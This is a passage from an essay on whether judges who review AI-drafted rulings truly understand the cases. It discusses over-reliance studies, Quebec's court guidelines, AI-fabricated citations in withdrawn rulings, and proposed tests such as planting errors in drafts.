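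The dilemma is a serious problem for a judge who reviews only the draft, but calling the AI's opinion "redundant" goes too far. A judge who has already decided doesn't need the opinion to reach a decision, but it may still be useful as a check. Parts of a judgment are also much easier to check than to produce, so a judge doesn't have to either redo all of it or take it on trust, as the dilemma assumes. She can confirm in a minute that a cited case exists or that the lease contains the words quoted from it. If she adds up the arrears herself, she understands the total as well as anyone.

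AI can save the judge a good deal of time in checking what a draft contains, but very little in checking for omissions. To know that the draft has left out nothing important, she has to read the file, which is a large part of deciding the case.

This matters because courts and agencies usually want AI in order to save time. The Los Angeles court can receive 30,000 default judgment requests in a year. At four minutes each, they take 2,000 hours, but they would take 10,000 if reading each file properly took twenty minutes. Nevada's plan to have AI draft its rulings on unemployment appeals, which Pasquale criticises, allowed only five minutes for each. In that time, a referee who had heard the claimant in person and formed a view might be able to check a draft against it, but one who knew the case only from the draft could confirm little more than that it read well.

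### Giving the AI a different job

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues against giving people the job of checking AI outputs. He points out that accuracy is a property of the system, while the person affected gets whatever the system and its human reviewer produce together, which can be worse. This is his reply to philosophers who say that an opaque system is acceptable in high-stakes decisions as long as it is accurate enough. He also accepts Vredenburgh's argument about informed self-advocacy. He thinks institutions can still use opaque AI, but should avoid systems whose output is the same as the final decision, or close to it, and look for roles in which a person can fully explain the decision without mentioning the AI.

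One of his examples, a hospital system for sepsis, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty, but gives no verdict on whether the patient has sepsis. Doctors then decide from test results that they know how to read. In a breast cancer screening trial, one radiologist and an AI system examined the scans independently, and either could send a patient for more tests. At a health insurer, software pays claims that score highly enough and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without AI.

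A court could copy the sepsis system fairly easily. Instead of a score of 78, the judge would receive a note that the tenant missed the first hearing, that the file may contain an explanation, and that nobody has asked about the tenant's current health. The judge would then use the hospital letter and the payslips to decide the case. The insurer's method would work badly in court, because ruling automatically for the tenant would harm the landlord. The screening method might work if the case went to another judge whenever the first judge and the AI disagreed, though courts have no equivalent of a biopsy to show which of them was right.

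Even a system that only asks questions can influence the judge's decision. If it never asked about the missed hearing, the judge might not think of it, and she could still explain her decision without mentioning the AI. Buijsman sees a version of this problem in the sepsis case, where the arrangement depends on doctors staying good at judging which tests they need.

### Do explanations make reviewers more careful?

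Early experiments showed that people can go wrong with AI advice by ignoring it or by relying on it too much. Buijsman describes a 2023 study by Max Schemmer and colleagues in which participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They scored 55.5% without the system and 53.9% with it, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system spent less time on the task and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

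The usual explanations of an AI's advice have not helped people much. According to Buijsman, studies that showed people feature weights or counterfactuals found little or no improvement in their decisions. People who saw these explanations were also no better at predicting what the system would do, so they may not have understood it any better. A few experiments did reduce over-reliance on the AI with explanations designed to make its answers easier to check. Buijsman still expects good explanations to help, though he admits that the evidence is limited.

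*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people checking whether statements were true. In cases where the AI was relatively unsure, showing people only search results and the evidence it had selected raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Other kinds of help did more good when the AI was right but more harm when it was wrong, and brought no overall gain. This supports the design of the Los Angeles assistant, which attaches quotations and tables from the file. But checking facts is simpler than judging, and if the selected evidence leaves out the hospital letter, the judge still has to read the file to find it.

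Evidence from working judges mostly concerns risk scores. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies of bail, sentencing and parole, including the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. In the trial, judges who saw a risk assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see one. Another study found that the scores' influence fell over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

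That is good news about scores, but the review excludes systems that generate documents, and I doubt that it carries over to drafts. A score gives the judge one more thing to consider, but she still has to read the file and write the decision. A finished draft lets her skip much of that work, so it is more tempting to accept.

A judge who overrides the machine does not necessarily understand the case better either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some improved on an algorithm's recommendations, apparently by making good use of facts it did not have, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. A court that measured independence by counting overrides would not distinguish between the two groups.

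*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment with generative AI in courts, which randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received JudgeGPT and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. In districts with a typical share of judges from the first group, courts resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases, and appeals fell slightly. Training on the tool also led judges to use it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify.

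Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports a test of quality in which another AI model compared judgments that the same judge had written before and after training. The model preferred the later judgment 59% of the time. Two experienced lawyers agreed with the model on 70.6% of a sample of 90 pairs, and with each other on 73%. These results are encouraging about the quality of the judgments, but they don't show whether judges caught the assistant's mistakes or could have defended their judgments without it. The fall in appeals is also ambiguous, because people may appeal less when judgments are better or when they are merely more convincing.

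Social service practitioners interviewed for *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025) worried that junior staff would fail to recognise poor AI outputs. One remarked that it would eventually be clear when a worker had not followed a recommendation. A cautious official might well therefore follow a doubtful recommendation, because she would have to explain herself if she rejected it and things went wrong.

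### Guidelines, rulings and incidents

Quebec's courts advise judges not to use generative AI to assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft any part of the analytical reasons. Their guidelines, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, date from 31 August 2026 and cover every level of court in the province up to the Court of Appeal. The courts call all of this a recommendation, but one passage says AI "must not be used" to formulate the reasons for a decision, as translated in CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

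A judge may still have AI prepare a strictly descriptive summary of a document or testimony, if she verifies it against the source. The guidelines distinguish reporting what someone said from selecting what is relevant or credible, which only the judge may do. This distinction is right but hard to apply, because any summary shorter than the file leaves something out. Leaving out the hospital letter, for example, in effect means deciding that it is irrelevant. Checking the summary against the whole file would catch the omission, but the guidelines acknowledge that such checking can use up much of the time saved.

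Before issuing them, Quebec's Superior Court tested AI tools with 22 volunteer judges. The tools had instructions to refuse requests to draft judgments, interpret legal texts or help with the decision itself. In the final survey, which 19 judges answered, 84% agreed that the tools had been useful without undermining their autonomy or judgment, and 21% said that the tools had sometimes sent them in a wrong or misleading direction (Superior Court of Québec, *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project*, 2026). The court had no control group and relied on the judges' own impressions, but a judge may not notice that a draft has influenced them.

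The same court has been strict with others. Blake (2026), in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, reports that in April 2026 it set aside a labour arbitrator's award because he had written the reasons with AI's help. According to The Tribune's *AI’s use in legal decisions poses major risks*, the precedents the arbitrator cited did not exist, and the judge ruled that the arbitrator could not delegate his decision to anyone, let alone a language model.

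Invented authorities exposed the arbitrator. Something similar happened in 2025, when two American federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew rulings that contained errors. Post-Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) reports that their staff had used AI on the drafts and the judges had approved them. Human approval failed to stop the kind of mistake that is easiest to check. It would presumably do worse with a draft in which every citation was real and one letter was missing.

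A judge may not know that she is reviewing an AI's work. The survey of 112 federal judges found that other court staff used AI more than judges did, and it warned that judges might not know about all of this use (Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*). The New York Senate bill that the Post-Journal describes would make it misconduct for a judge to use fabricated authority knowingly or recklessly. Using AI would not be misconduct in itself, so the bill would not penalize a judge who signed an accurate AI draft without reading the file.

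She would also face little risk from a lawsuit. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man sued the Nevada judge who had handled his family case, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI, "without any discretionary human thought", and that her ruling was therefore not a judicial act. In August 2026, according to the extracts in Reason, the federal court held that judicial immunity applied because issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function. The court never examined whether the allegation was true. The plaintiff was not an ideal person to test the point, since the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* required him to explain why the court should not declare him a vexatious litigant.

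The majority in the Australian *Pintarich* case held that there was no decision without a mental process. The federal court in Nevada was willing to treat a ruling as a judicial act even assuming that no human had thought about it, but it was deciding only whether someone could sue the judge. A litigant can still raise the same complaint on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings, if he can find evidence for it.

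### What the reviewer would have to do

A judge can have her own understanding of a case even if she got it from a machine. A student who learns a proof from a teacher understands it once she can use it on a new problem, and a judge could learn the same way from a good AI draft. She would understand the case once she could handle it without the draft.

To supply the understanding herself, the judge would have to read what the parties submitted, or at least every document that bears on a disputed point, and not only the AI's selection. She would need to know which facts the outcome depends on and what would change her mind. She would also need enough time, and the freedom to reject the recommendation without having to justify herself more than if she had accepted it. She should sign the AI's reasons only if they persuaded her, and she should add any others that did.

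Forming a view before seeing the draft protects the judge from being led by it and leaves evidence of her own analysis, though she could understand the case without doing so. Quebec's guidelines come with an optional checklist that judges can use to check whether they worked out their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. Software could enforce this by withholding the recommendation until the judge had entered a result and her main reasons. Judges' deliberations are confidential, so the tenant could not normally read that note. A court could still let an appeal judge confirm that the note exists and that the judgment either follows it or explains the change.

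Courts can also test reviewers as a group. Suppose a court gives 100 judges an invented eviction file with a draft that orders eviction, and gives another 100 the same file with an equally good draft that suspends the order. If 80 of the first group evict and 30 of the second do, the choice of draft has changed the eviction rate by 50 percentage points. If the judges had worked the case out for themselves, the two groups should evict at almost the same rate.

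A court could find out what reviewers check by planting errors in drafts. It could prepare 100 drafts for invented cases, cite a non-existent precedent in 50, and omit a decisive document in the case file from the other 50. If reviewers caught 45 of the false precedents but only 10 of the omissions, the court would know that they were checking the drafts without reading the case files.

Neither test shows whether the tenant's own judge understood her case. To check this, a colleague could pick a few judgments at random each month, soon after they were signed, and question the judge without letting her look at the draft. The colleague might ask whether the ruling would change if the tenant's illness were chronic, or if the landlord showed that the hospital letter was for the wrong week. A judge who had to reopen the draft to answer would not have understood the case herself. Few judges could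 pass after four minutes with a file, so a court that took the test seriously would also have to limit how many files it gave them.
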